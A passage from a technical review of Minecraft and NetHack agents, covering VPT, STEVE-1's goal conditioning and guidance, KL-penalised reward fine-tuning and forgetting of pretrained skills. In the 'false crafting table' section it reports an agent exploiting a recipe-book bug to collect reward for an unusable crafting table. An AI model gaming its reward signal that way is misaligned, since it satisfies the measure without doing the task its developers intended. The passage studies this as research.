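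3. Jump ahead again, make the new clip the goal for the frames in between, and repeat until the 640 frames run out.

Suppose a contractor walks up to a tree and breaks off a log, and the procedure happens to pick the moment the log breaks. The frames leading up to that moment are then given a breaking log as their goal, without anyone having to write an instruction, and the network learns that players with this goal walk to trees. Because each sequence contains several goals in succession, the network is also trained to switch between them.

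The policy adds a transformed copy of the goal embedding to its representation of each frame. Training minimises the same sum as VPT's pretraining did, but with the goals z included:

Σₜ −log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z₁, …, zₜ)

Training leaves out the goal 10% of the time, so the same network can also produce the goal-free probabilities that guidance needs.

The data consist of 54 million frames, about a month of play. Contractors produced 39 million while building houses or trying to obtain a diamond pickaxe, and VPT models produced the other 15 million. For each model-generated episode, Lifshitz and colleagues drew two models from a set of five, including two that OpenAI had tuned on rewards. They switched between the two at random, about every 50 seconds on average. They also made the agent spin round at random moments, to get more examples of an agent abruptly changing what it was doing.

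More than a quarter of the fine-tuning data is therefore behaviour that VPT models already had. On those frames, fine-tuning teaches the network which goal goes with which existing behaviour. It also trains the network on those behaviours again, which should keep it from forgetting them, but gives it no practice in acting against them. The contractors' play could provide some, but contractors have no more reason than other players to make a wooden pickaxe when they could make a stone one.

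The policy described so far accepts only clips as goals. To handle text, STEVE-1 adds a small text-to-goal network that turns MineCLIP's embedding of an instruction into the embedding of a matching clip. The team labelled 2,000 clips by hand, less than half an hour of play in total. They then had GPT-3.5 write 8,000 more instructions and searched recorded play for the five clips closest to each of the 10,000 instructions. When they removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" and retrained the text-to-goal network, STEVE-1 could still dig holes and collect dirt when instructed to. They attribute this to MineCLIP, which provides most of the system's text understanding.

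Many of the clips the search found showed a player hitting a block without breaking it. STEVE-1 avoided breaking blocks when given one of these clips as its goal. Breaking blocks is one of the most common things players do, so this is a notable case of a goal suppressing a habit. Lifshitz and colleagues mention it only in passing, as a fault they fixed by choosing slightly later clips.

### Results against VPT

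Each test episode lasted two and a half minutes. Lifshitz and colleagues recorded the farthest STEVE-1 got from its starting point and the most logs, seeds and dirt it held at any one time. They ran ten episodes for each instruction and 110 with the early-game VPT model, which received no instruction. For caption-steered VPT they used the published results, which come from episodes twice as long. The table shows STEVE-1's results as multiples of each baseline's results, and the baseline in the last column is STEVE-1 with guidance turned off.

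| | Unsteered early-game model | Caption-steered VPT | STEVE-1 without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Wood | 4.9 | 4.4 | 15 |
| Seeds | 22 | 8.1 | 23 |
| Distance | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Ten episodes is a small sample, but it is enough for effects this large. With its best dirt prompt, STEVE-1 collected 26.7 blocks on average (95% confidence interval 19.9 to 33.5). The size of the improvement relative to VPT depends heavily on what VPT does by default. VPT collects very little dirt in this time without instructions, so even a modest amount is many times its baseline. It already chops trees, which leaves less room for improvement there.

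The instructions also reduced behaviour that they did not mention. For example, when the goal was to break a flower, STEVE-1 collected fewer logs than the unsteered early-game model. If the instruction had only added flower-breaking to the usual routine, STEVE-1 would have chopped more trees. However, the experiment did not compare this with STEVE-1 playing without a goal, so some of the reduction may come from fine-tuning. The result also doesn't show whether tree-chopping would return once the goal was removed.

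The team also gave STEVE-1 clips of eleven different tasks and checked by hand which tasks it carried out. For eight of the clips, it did best at the task shown. For the other three, it broke wood more than leaves, explored more than it swam, and swam more than it went underwater. Each time it probably favored the more common activity, which would fit with the prior still having some influence. But these tasks are also easy to confuse, since a clip of someone breaking leaves shows a tree and a clip of someone diving shows water. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that biases from pretraining can remain after instruction tuning.

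None of the eleven tasks repeats the pickaxe test. The team lists making a wooden pickaxe among the things STEVE-1 can do, provided that the agent is already looking at a crafting table and has the materials. But it doesn't say there whether the agent also had the cobblestone for a stone pickaxe, and without cobblestone there is no conflict. STEVE-1 has at least partial success with flowers and animals, where the caption-steered model failed. It can break flowers, though less reliably than it does other tasks, and it can hit a sheep, pig or cow that it is close to and looking at.

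### What guidance adds

Without guidance, STEVE-1 often ignored its goal, as the caption-steered model had. With guidance, it collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood. The measured gains range from 1.7 times for distance to 23 times for seeds, though Lifshitz and colleagues describe the improvement as "orders of magnitude". For wood and dirt, results were best at a guidance scale λ of about 5 to 7 and got worse beyond that.

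Comparing these factors with the gains over VPT shows how weak the goal signal is without guidance. With guidance, STEVE-1 collects 4.9 times as much wood as the unsteered early-game model and 15 times as much as it does without guidance. An unguided STEVE-1 given the goal of chopping wood would therefore collect only about a third as much as the unsteered model. For seeds, the two would be roughly equal. The calculation is rough because the factors come from separate experiments that may have used different kinds of goals, and fine-tuning may also have reduced how much wood the policy collects by default. Still, fine-tuning seems to have taught the policy to distinguish between goals but given them little influence on its actions.

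In a shorter experiment, the team compared the usual policy, whose training sometimes dropped the goal to make guidance possible, with one that always saw a goal in training. Without guidance, the policy that always saw a goal did slightly better on a few measures. Only the usual policy could use guidance, and with λ = 3 it collected two to three times as many items. Guidance made little difference to distance.

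A feature of *CrafterDojo* suggests one reason for the weak signal. It rebuilds VPT and STEVE-1 for Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game, using play generated by trained agents instead of people. When the preceding frames already make the next action obvious, the goal has nothing to add, so training on that frame does little to make the policy use it. *CrafterDojo* therefore weights each frame during fine-tuning:

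wₜ ∝ −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), up to a cap

The probability is the one the policy gives the action without seeing the goal. If it is 99%, the frame's weight is 0.01 before rescaling. If it is 10%, the weight is 2.3, about 230 times as much, unless the cap is lower. Crafter also needed a different way of choosing goals. An agent there can place a table, make a pickaxe and make a sword in three steps, and random intervals would put all three under one goal, so the relabelling starts a new segment whenever a recognisable event occurs. The resulting agent still uses guidance.

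### Skills from pretraining

If steering only redirects existing skills, STEVE-1 should depend on skills that VPT already had. Lifshitz and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning from four starting points for 100 million frames each: random weights, the foundation model, the early-game model and a model that OpenAI had tuned on rewards. The agent that started from random weights learned to collect dirt fairly well but, unlike the pretrained agents, could not find and chop down trees. Dirt is usually underfoot, whereas collecting wood requires finding a tree, walking up to it and keeping the view steady while attacking. The fine-tuning data were enough to teach the easier skill, and the harder one came from pretraining. This supports redirection, but it doesn't show that goal training could never teach tree-chopping, because the fine-tuning data contain only about 750 hours of play, roughly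 a hundredth of what VPT learned from.

The agent's response to goals improved unevenly during fine-tuning. With clips as goals, distance travelled and seed collection barely improved after 20 million frames, while wood and dirt collection stayed roughly level until 60 million and then rose quickly. The team also measured each quantity under unrelated goals, and those results scaled differently, so fine-tuning was not simply making the agent collect more of everything. None of the tasks got worse with more training, but this is only mild evidence against forgetting because the data contain plenty of examples of these tasks.

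More fine-tuning also made the agent follow goals less literally. When the goal was to look up and punch a tree to get wood, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air, while a version trained on more data first walked over to a tree. VPT already walked to trees before fine-tuning, so the longer training seems to have made the agent better at matching the goal to the right existing behavior.

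### Goals that need preparation

Players gather wood before they make planks, so VPT's prior contains whole sequences as well as single actions. Even so, STEVE-1 almost never built a tower or made wooden planks when given only a clip of the final task. When Lifshitz and colleagues gave it the goals in order, for 1,500 frames each, it built a tower in 50% of episodes and made planks in 70%. In the tower task, it collected dirt until the goal changed, then built with the dirt.

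The relabelling procedure probably explains the failure. A goal in training is never more than 200 frames, or ten seconds, ahead. When a player spends a minute gathering wood to make planks, the data therefore labels that work with goals such as reaching a tree or breaking a log. It contains no example in which planks are the goal and chopping is the right thing to do for the next minute. Raising the limit to 300 or 400 frames made results worse, and the team suspects that distant goals add noise because they have less to do with the current action. STEVE-1 could still gather materials when that was the goal, but it didn't do so when given only the final goal.

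In a partial exception, STEVE-1 sometimes gathered logs and built a small tower after 60 million frames of fine-tuning, when the tower was its only goal. The tower in the clip was made of logs, so the goal probably directed the agent to wood.

Newer Minecraft agents supply the sequence automatically. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to choose one short task at a time and a lower-level policy to carry it out with mouse and keyboard. Another network estimates when the task is complete. With the lower-level policy unchanged, the full system more than doubled success on long tasks compared with switching tasks after a fixed time, as Lifshitz and colleagues did. The planner may choose only tasks the policy can do, so it redirects the policy without changing its habits. Tang and colleagues report a score of 85.0% on MineStudio Bench, a set of short tasks,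 but this doesn't show whether the policy would follow an instruction that conflicts with its habits.

### Tuning the goal and freezing the policy

The wording of an instruction can matter as much as the task. STEVE-1 collected an average of 9.2 blocks of dirt when prompted with "get dirt" and 26.7 when prompted with "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt". Longer prompts also produced 1.6 times as much wood and 3.3 times as many seeds. Because the policy was the same throughout, a poor result with one wording is weak evidence that a habit is overriding the instruction; the text may have produced a poor goal embedding instead.

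Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, dispense with wording and adjust the goal embedding directly. They freeze the policy and train only the 512 numbers of the goal. Starting from an ordinary prompt, they run the agent many times, select the 180 best and 180 worst episodes, and pair each good episode τ⁺ with a bad one τ⁻. Training then minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(τ⁺ | g) / π(τ⁺ | g₀)) − log(π(τ⁻ | g) / π(τ⁻ | g₀))])

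where g is the goal being tuned, g₀ is the starting goal, π(τ | g) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives the actions in an episode, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the new goal makes good episodes likelier relative to bad ones.

In GROOT, another Minecraft agent that follows goals, tuning the goal to imitate only the good episodes cut success at mining obsidian from 42% to 18%, while tuning on pairs of good and bad episodes raised it to 57%. Zhao and colleagues explain that imitating successes doesn't penalise the unsuccessful behaviour that dominates the agent's play.

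For STEVE-1, the average relative improvement was 81.6% in the settings used for tuning and 36.9% in unfamiliar ones. Much of the first average comes from two tasks, which rose from 4.2% to 21.8% and from 1.3% to 6.2%. The median improvement was about 30%. Performance on one task fell from 2.9% to 1.0%. The average leaves out two tasks at which STEVE-1 never succeeded before or after tuning.

Since the weights did not change, the frozen network could already do everything the tuned agent did, so these gains must come from redirection. They show that an ordinary prompt can leave much of a policy's ability unused. The frozen network had already been through STEVE-1's fine-tuning, though, so the gains don't show that untuned VPT had the same abilities. The two tasks that stayed at zero also don't prove that the policy lacks the skill. The method learns from the difference between success and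 failure, so if every attempt fails, it has nothing to learn from and may never find a suitable goal even if one exists.

Zhao and colleagues compared goal tuning with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, on six tasks, using GROOT rather than STEVE-1. In the settings used for tuning, full fine-tuning did better on three tasks and goal tuning on two, with one tie. The gap was largest on a task where the success rate was 31.0% for the untuned policy, 44.6% after goal tuning and 62.2% after full fine-tuning. But when the team changed the location, the tools or the position of objects, goal tuning did better on all six tasks, by 13.4% on average. On the task that had shown the largest gap, full fine-tuning reached only 21.2%, compared with 20.0% for the untuned policy, so most of its earlier gain was specific to the training scenes.

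In unfamiliar settings, full fine-tuning did better than the untuned policy on all six tasks but gained less than goal tuning, although the team warns that full fine-tuning often degrades generalisation. There was also little sign of forgetting when the team trained all the weights on four tasks in sequence, with nothing to protect the earlier ones. In unfamiliar settings, success at mining obsidian was 6.0% immediately after training on it and 6.8% after three more tasks. Success at a task with pumpkins fell from 23.6% to 20.4% after two more. These training runs were short and used little data, so they are weak evidence about the much longer reward training that Baker and colleagues gave VPT.

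### Conflicting and missing instructions

Recent systematic tests of conflicting and missing instructions come from robotics, where policies also learn by imitation. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three robot-arm policies that take camera images and a text instruction. Each had trained on simulated scenes where demonstrators had shown only a few of the possible tasks. With instructions, the policies completed 94% to 97% of the tasks they had trained on. Without instructions, the three policies still completed 18.5%, 51.7% and 69.1%. On a set of tasks that all shared one scene, so that the images didn't reveal which task to do, they completed about 10% or less without instructions.

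The team then asked for a different task that was possible in the same scene. The most successful of the three policies, π0.5, completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the task it had trained on in 60.9%. This resembles the pickaxe test, but here the team measured rates. In one group of tests, removing the object used in the training task raised the three policies' average success at the requested task from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore do some of the tasks they had failed, but the familiar object had diverted them.

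Fang and colleagues also tried a version of guidance that exaggerates the difference between the arm movements the policy predicts with and without the instruction, instead of the difference between logits. The best version, which used a separate network to predict the movements without an instruction, raised π0.5's success at the requested task from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered its completion of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Guidance weakened the habit much more than it improved performance on the new task, and in many trials the robot must have completed neither. Guidance may have worked better in Minecraft because VPT's training data contained so much digging and chopping, whereas the robots' training data contained few or no demonstrations of the requested tasks in the same scenes.

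A policy can also keep following a habit after its instruction changes partway through a task. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which earlier, weaker versions of a robot policy often continued towards an object after the instruction had switched to another. A plausible cause is that in the demonstrations, a gripper that reaches an object usually grasps it. The newer version grasps the new object, although its arm still moves briefly towards the old one immediately after the switch.

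## Experiments that fine-tune the Minecraft policy with rewards

Fine-tuning with rewards changes the network itself and can reinforce a rare behaviour until it becomes routine, whereas guidance can only amplify what the network already does with some probability. When Baker and colleagues trained VPT to obtain a diamond pickaxe, the agent became more reliable than their contractors at making iron pickaxes. But how far it got depended heavily on which cloned model it started from and on the KL penalty.

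### Narrower imitation before rewards

Before using rewards, the team narrowed the policy with more behavioral cloning on early-game videos. These videos came from the same 70,000 hours that the foundation model had trained on. The team picked videos with descriptions such as "from scratch" or "episode 1" and kept the first five minutes of each. The resulting model did more of what the foundation model already did. For example, it collected 4.3 times as many logs.

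For the house-building data, contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house from dirt, wood and sand in a new world. Many spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools. The model trained on this data made 59 times as many planks as the foundation model and collected 7 times as many logs. It also gained a new skill, making wooden and stone tools.

The datasets probably explain the difference. Training on the early-game videos shifts the policy towards what players do in their first minutes but gives it no new data. The house-building recordings were new to the network, and they came from people who all had the same aim and often began the same way. The recordings also included the exact keypresses, whereas the inverse dynamics model had to infer those in the web videos.

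Even so, the new skills depended on pretraining. A network trained from scratch on the house-building data did far worse. The team also repeated the house-building training on foundation models trained on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours of play. Only the model trained on the full dataset made stone tools. It was also seven times the size of the others, so the extra data may not fully explain the result.

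### The diamond pickaxe task

The agent has ten minutes to obtain a diamond pickaxe, starting with nothing in a new survival world. If it dies, it drops everything and reappears near where it started, and the ten minutes keep counting down.

The agent would almost never earn a reward given only for the pickaxe, so the team rewarded every item a player needs along the way, starting with logs. They also rewarded coal, torches and a few extra logs, which they expected to be useful. The agent earns a reward for each item it obtains, up to a set quantity.

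| Tier | Items and quantities rewarded | Total available |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 1 crafting table, 1 wooden pickaxe, 11 cobblestone, 1 stone pickaxe, 1 furnace | 8 |
| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 4 |
| Iron | 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 12 |
| Diamond | Any number of diamonds (8/3 each) and diamond pickaxes (8 each) | No limit |

Within each of the first three tiers, the total reward is the same for every kind of item. All 20 planks together earn as much as one crafting table, so the agent has no incentive to collect planks instead of making the table.

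The rewards are still sparse. After making an iron pickaxe, people often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond. The rewards can also be deceptive, because the quickest way to earn one can make the next harder to get. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, it gets cobblestone fastest by digging straight down and leaving its crafting table behind. But it needs a table to turn the cobblestone into a stone pickaxe. Picking up the table first takes only a few seconds and would make the stone pickaxe easier to get, but an agent that has never made one can't have learned this from its rewards. Players' habits can help, since people who know the game tend to plan for the next tool.

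Training ran for about six days and 1.4 million episodes. The episodes total about 27 years of play, more than three times as much as the foundation model learned from.

### How far each starting point got

The team ran the full training from three starting points, and from one of them both with and without the KL penalty.

| Starting point | KL penalty | Average reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
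| Random weights | No | Almost none | Some sticks, but never logs reliably |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | The whole sequence, including some diamond pickaxes |
| Early-game model | No | No more than about 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The 4 in the last row is the maximum total reward for those four items. The agent that started from random weights got its sticks by breaking leaves, which is easier than chopping down a tree but rarely yields sticks.

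The agent that started from the foundation model stopped improving once its reward reached about the value of all the wood and stone items, three pieces of iron ore and a little coal. Baker and colleagues think the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron, even with the materials in hand. This is the limit on discovery that the mathematics suggested.

Starting from the early-game model solved this problem, but five-minute clips of new worlds probably contain little smelting, so the benefit may have been indirect. An agent that makes its first tools sooner reaches the furnace more often and has more chances to smelt something by accident. It also reaches this stage earlier in training, when the penalty still strongly preserves whatever the policy learned about furnaces from the videos.

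The house-building model was the most capable before reward training and already made stone tools. In a preliminary comparison, its reward rose faster at first, but after 800,000 episodes the agent that started from the early-game model had a slightly higher reward and was more likely to smelt iron. One possible reason is that contractors building a house from dirt, wood and sand had no use for iron, so training on their play may have made smelting even less likely. This comparison used a stronger penalty, a higher learning rate and a flatter reward than the main runs.

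### Why the run without a penalty stalled

Without the penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes and obtained only the four items that the early-game model could already make. An agent that started from the same weights but trained with the penalty went on to make wooden pickaxes and much else, so the starting network had enough ability for rewards to build on. Baker and colleagues conclude that the agent without the penalty lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe while learning to chop logs and craft planks.

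This result is consistent with forgetting, but removing the penalty may have had other effects. At the standard learning rate, the agent without a penalty didn't even learn to collect logs. The team tried five learning rates and used the best, which was less than a sixth of the standard one. They suspect that the penalty also prevents any single update from changing the policy too much, especially early on, when the agent's estimates of future reward are still poor. The two agents therefore differed in learning rate as well as in the penalty. The lower learning rate alone probably doesn't explain the stall, since the agent made no progress for more than a million episodes.

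Poor exploration is a more serious alternative explanation, because the penalty had replaced the usual entropy bonus. Baker and colleagues gave the run from random weights an entropy bonus but mention none for the early-game run without a penalty. If that run had neither, the agent may have stopped trying anything beyond collecting the four items it could already get. It would then have stalled even if it had kept the ability to make a pickaxe.

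Each version was run only once, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference between a reward of 4 and one of 25, and the team argues that deep learning results tend to vary little between runs. The runs are therefore good evidence that the penalty mattered, but weaker evidence that it worked by preventing forgetting. To test that explanation, one could give the stalled agent a crafting table, planks and sticks and see whether it ever makes a pickaxe, or replace the penalty with an entropy bonus. Researchers have since measured forgetting more directly in the game NetHack.

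### Comparison with human players

The best agent's results are close to those of contractors who were asked to obtain a diamond pickaxe.

| Item | Agent | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% of episodes | 57% |
| Diamonds | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The contractors had twenty minutes for the task, but their figures appear to count what they had after ten. They may therefore have hurried less than an agent trained with a ten-minute limit.

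The agent's advantage over the contractors comes entirely from the stages up to the iron pickaxe. Both the agent and the contractors went on to get diamonds in about a quarter of the episodes where they had an iron pickaxe. The agent does badly at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe. Contractors who found diamonds made one about 80% of the time, compared with about one time in eight for the agent.

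A shortage of diamonds is probably not the main reason. The rewards for everything short of diamonds total 24, and up to a fifth of episodes never produce an iron pickaxe, so an average reward of 25 suggests that the episodes with diamonds usually yielded several. The agent may have had too little practice at crafting, since it seldom had the materials. The reward may also have discouraged it from stopping to craft, because each further diamond adds 8/3, with no limit, and an agent that has just found some may be close to more.

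### New behaviour and old habits

The finished agent mines in efficient patterns, explores caves and returns to crafting tables it placed earlier. When it moves on to iron tools, it burns its wooden pickaxes as furnace fuel. The foundation model did none of this mining or smelting without fine-tuning.

These behaviours clearly differ from what the policy does by default, but its prior may already have given them some probability. Experienced players also explore caves and burn tools they no longer need, so the pretraining videos probably contain examples. Baker and colleagues don't report how often players in the videos do these things, or how likely the untuned policy is to do them when it has the materials. Since OpenAI released the weights, others could give the foundation model iron ore and a wooden pickaxe, place it in front of a furnace, and see whether it burns the pickaxe as fuel.

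The reward may explain why the agent burns its wooden pickaxe as fuel, since this leaves more coal for torches. One piece of coal makes four torches, which together earn 0.5, and a wooden pickaxe is of little further use once the agent has a stone one.

The agent rarely places torches, uses coal as fuel or collects the three spare logs, although the team added these items to the reward. The spare logs are worth only 0.375 in total, which may not justify the time needed to collect them. The agent earns its reward for coal and torches by obtaining them, not by using them, and placing a torch brings only an indirect benefit, such as better visibility or fewer enemies.

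It is unclear whether reward training removed the habit of lighting caves while mining, which is common among players, because the cloned models were not seen to make torches in free play and may never have had the habit. Baker and colleagues also don't report whether the tuned agent still picks flowers or eats berries, as the foundation model does. Mathematically, habits with no effect on reward should tend to survive, but the success rates don't test this.

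### The false crafting table

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a different account of the foundation-model run in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 stories about AI systems that surprised their developers. They report that the agent found a bug involving Minecraft's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item in the book and closes the inventory before the ingredients appear in the crafting grid, the item can show up in the inventory without having been crafted. The player can't use it, but the reward function counts it as obtained.

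The agent learned to get its reward for a crafting table this way, but without a working table it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe. The researchers thought this was the main reason that the agent trained from the foundation model didn't learn even the steps needed to make a pickaxe.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, where the agent fine-tuned from the foundation model learned everything up to iron ore and furnaces. The bug can't account for the iron ore, because mining it requires a stone pickaxe. Baker and colleagues attribute the failure to smelting and don't mention the bug.

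Dharna and colleagues may be describing an earlier version of the experiment, or the original story may have been about the iron pickaxe, which needs the ingots that the run never produced. Their co-author Jeff Clune also worked on VPT, and they describe the bug in enough detail to be credible. But their account is imprecise elsewhere, saying that the team used reinforcement learning for tasks such as building a house and running a farm, whereas the 2022 paper reports it only for the diamond pickaxe. The 2022 paper is the better source for how far the run got, since it tracked each item throughout training.

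If the account of the bug is correct, reward training pulled the agent away from what players do. A false crafting table earns the agent the same reward as a real one and uses no planks, but players have no reason to collect tables that don't work. The penalty did not stop the agent from collecting them.

The agent that started from the early-game model avoided this problem. The researchers attribute this to its stronger tendency to craft tables properly. Once an agent regularly goes on to make tools and mine ore, it loses far more reward from a false table than it gains by saving planks. The pretrained habit therefore seems to have determined how the agent learned to earn reward, even though both agents trained on the same rewards.

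### Reward training on many tasks

VPT's reward training produced an agent for one task. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to train a Minecraft agent on about 100,000 tasks. Training started from ROCKET-2, which had learned by imitation to act on a specified object. ROCKET-2 receives each goal as an image from another viewpoint, with the object outlined, and a label for the action, such as breaking or hunting.

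A program generated the tasks by choosing a place in a random world, adding objects and animals, and starting the agent some distance away. The agent earned a reward only if it succeeded. Training on a mix of starting distances of about 20, 40 and 60 blocks worked better than training only at 60, even though the agent saw a third as many of the hardest tasks. The easier tasks gave it early successes to learn from, much as the rewards for logs and planks did for VPT.

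Average success rose from 7% to 28%, and success with a bow and arrow rose from less than 1% to 28%. Cai and colleagues describe the archery result as bringing out a rare ability from pretraining, since the imitation data included archery. On that reading, the rewards redirected the agent toward a skill it already had, even though its behaviour changed a great deal.

The team also used a KL penalty towards the starting policy. The initial weight, decay rate and number of training iterations matched VPT's, but the team put the trained policy first in the divergence, which makes it harder to bring out behaviour that is very rare in the starting policy. The archery result shows that large changes are still possible when the starting policy succeeds occasionally.

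When the team removed the penalty and changed nothing else, not even the learning rate, performance fluctuated and later collapsed. This agent lost skills that were already earning it rewards, whereas Baker and colleagues were worried about skills disappearing before they earned any. The collapse therefore looks more like unstable training, which supports their suspicion that the penalty also keeps updates from being too large.

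A policy without pretraining failed to learn the tasks, as in VPT's experiments. STEVE-1's success rate also stayed close to zero when the team used text instructions to train it on the same kinds of task, except for approaching objects. Cai and colleagues attribute this to language, which gives an agent little help in finding a distant or hidden object. But an agent that almost never succeeds also gets almost no reward to learn from, whatever form its goals take, so the failure doesn't show that STEVE-1's habits resist change through rewards.

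One measurement directly tested what remained of the pretraining. ROCKET-2 had learned to predict whether the target was visible and where it was on the screen, as well as to choose actions. Reward training did nothing to maintain these predictions, yet they were only slightly worse afterwards on the original imitation data. This may be partly because the team kept the image-processing network frozen, but the result still suggests that the layers above it retained the ability to locate objects.

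The team then tested the agent in places where it had never trained: two other simulated 3D environments and a real robot car. In each, it did better after reward training than before. In the hardest test with the car, the agent had to drive round a paper box to reach a yellow ball hidden behind it. ROCKET-2 often just turned on the spot and reached the ball in 3 of 12 trials. The reward-trained agent reached it in 8 of 12, sometimes after setting off in the wrong direction. Twelve trials each are too few to rule out luck, but the improvement in the simulated environments also suggests that reward training helped. If reward training had only taught the agent how to respond to familiar Minecraft scenes, the agent should have behaved like ROCKET-2 in these new settings. However, the tests didn't include goals that conflicted with a strong habit, so they don't show that the training had overridden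 one.

Cai and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model may know how to climb by placing blocks underfoot or to block attacks with a shield, but the fine-tuned agent rarely did either, even when it would have helped. They attribute this to the lack of any reward for using these skills. However, they infer this explanation from the agent's failures and don't compare how often it used the skills before and after training, so the skills may have been just as rare before.

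## Experiments with human-play and expert priors in other games

Baker and colleagues suspected that VPT's run without a KL penalty stalled because the agent had forgotten how to make a pickaxe, but they did not report testing this by giving it the materials. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) ran the equivalent test in other games. At intervals during training, they started the agent in a late part of the game and measured how well it played there. The agent quickly lost skills, including ones it would need later to earn more reward.

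### Skills an agent needs later

Wołczyk and colleagues divide a game's situations into close ones, which the agent meets soon after the start, and far ones, which it can reach only by getting through the close ones. Early in fine-tuning, nearly all of the agent's experience is close. Each update changes weights that also produce its behaviour in far situations, and the agent isn't there to notice the damage. This can happen in two cases:

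- In a **state coverage gap**, the pretrained policy plays the far part well but never learned the close part. For example, an agent that has practised a game only from level 7 onwards now has to start at level 1. By the time it gets through the early levels, it can no longer play level 7.
- In an **imperfect cloning gap**, the policy imitates a demonstrator who is good at every level, but copies it with small errors. The errors add up, so the agent usually dies on level 1 and seldom sees level 7, where it would have done reasonably well. While reward training corrects its play on level 1, its play on level 7 gets worse.

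VPT has an imperfect cloning gap. Its training videos show players smelting iron, but left alone it gets no further than a crafting table.

A toy problem with two weights shows how the damage occurs. An agent on a line must walk right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it steps right with probability σ(w·o + b), where σ is the logistic function. Pretraining covers only the way back. If c is small, the two observations are almost the same, so the agent learns to go left mainly by lowering b, which also makes it more likely to step left on the way out.

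Suppose c is 0.1 and pretraining, starting from zero weights, brings w·o + b to −4 on the way back, so the agent steps left 98% of the time. Reward training then teaches it to step right 98% of the time on the way out. The same updates raise w·o + b on the way back to about 3.8. If the agent had no chance to practise the return journey in the meantime, it would pick up the apple and walk away from home 98% of the time. With c = 1, the same training would leave the return journey unchanged. The reward favours walking home throughout, so the agent loses this habit only as a side effect of learning the way out. In the experiments, forgetting was worse when c was small. It was also worse when the apple was farther away, because the agent took longer to reach it for the first time.

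### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for each game, so an agent must learn general skills rather than memorise a map. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a policy that other researchers had cloned from 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based bot, so the prior comes from an expert program rather than human play. The clone scores about 5,200 points but rarely leaves the first dungeon level, while AutoAscend goes deeper.

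The team fine-tuned the clone to increase its game score, with and without three ways of retaining what it knew. Kickstarting adds the penalty

KL(π_pt, π_θ), averaged over situations the agent meets in its own games

where π_pt is the cloned policy and π_θ the policy in training. This is the formula that Baker and colleagues print for VPT, with the pretrained policy first. Behaviour-cloning replay uses the same divergence but averages it over stored situations from pretraining, in this case from about 8,000 of AutoAscend's games. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the network's weights, especially those that matter most to its pretrained behaviour.

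| Training | Average score | Average dungeon depth |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no fine-tuning | 5,218 | not given |
| Reward training from random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with replay | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning reduced the agent's score by nearly 90%, leaving it slightly below that of an agent that had never seen the game. Kickstarting doubled the score. The kickstarted agent's scores still varied widely between games, with some reaching 50,000 and many staying near 1,000.

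These results help assess whether VPT's run stalled because it lacked any incentive to explore. The NetHack team turned off the entropy bonus when it used a retention method, which implies that plain fine-tuning kept the bonus. Plain fine-tuning still did worst, so a missing bonus can't explain the collapse in NetHack. That makes forgetting a more plausible explanation for VPT too, although the two failures look different. VPT's agent could still make the four items it started with but didn't learn to make others, whereas the NetHack agent ended up far below where it started.

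To measure forgetting directly, Wołczyk and colleagues had AutoAscend play until it reached a given level, saved the game, and let the agent take over. They used 200 saved games each for level 4 and Sokoban, a side branch where the player pushes boxes into pits. On level 4, the agent consistently did better with either kickstarting or replay than with plain fine-tuning. Solving Sokoban brings no immediate points but gives access to equipment that helps a great deal later.

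Plain fine-tuning destroyed the Sokoban skill. The team finds this unsurprising because other strategies bring rewards sooner, but interference from training on the first level seems a likelier cause. An agent that almost never leaves that level gets few chances to learn that a puzzle deeper in the dungeon isn't worth solving.

Kickstarting also had trouble preserving the skill because its penalty applies only to the agent's own games, which contain no Sokoban levels early on. Replay did better because its stored games include the puzzle. In ordinary games, the kickstarted agent filled an average of only 0.04 pits. The highest-scoring agent therefore did not keep the most of its prior.

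VPT's penalty probably has the same weakness for furnaces. Reward training that also replayed video frames of players at furnaces would show whether this weakness is why the run from the foundation model never smelted iron.

The kickstarted agent also explored the dungeon more like AutoAscend than the clone had, even though the penalty pulled it towards the clone. Most likely the reward corrected the errors that had been killing the agent early, so it reached places where the behaviour it had copied from AutoAscend was useful. If so, part of the gain came from getting the agent to use skills it already had, though the scores don't show how much.

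### When the pretrained policy has nothing useful to copy

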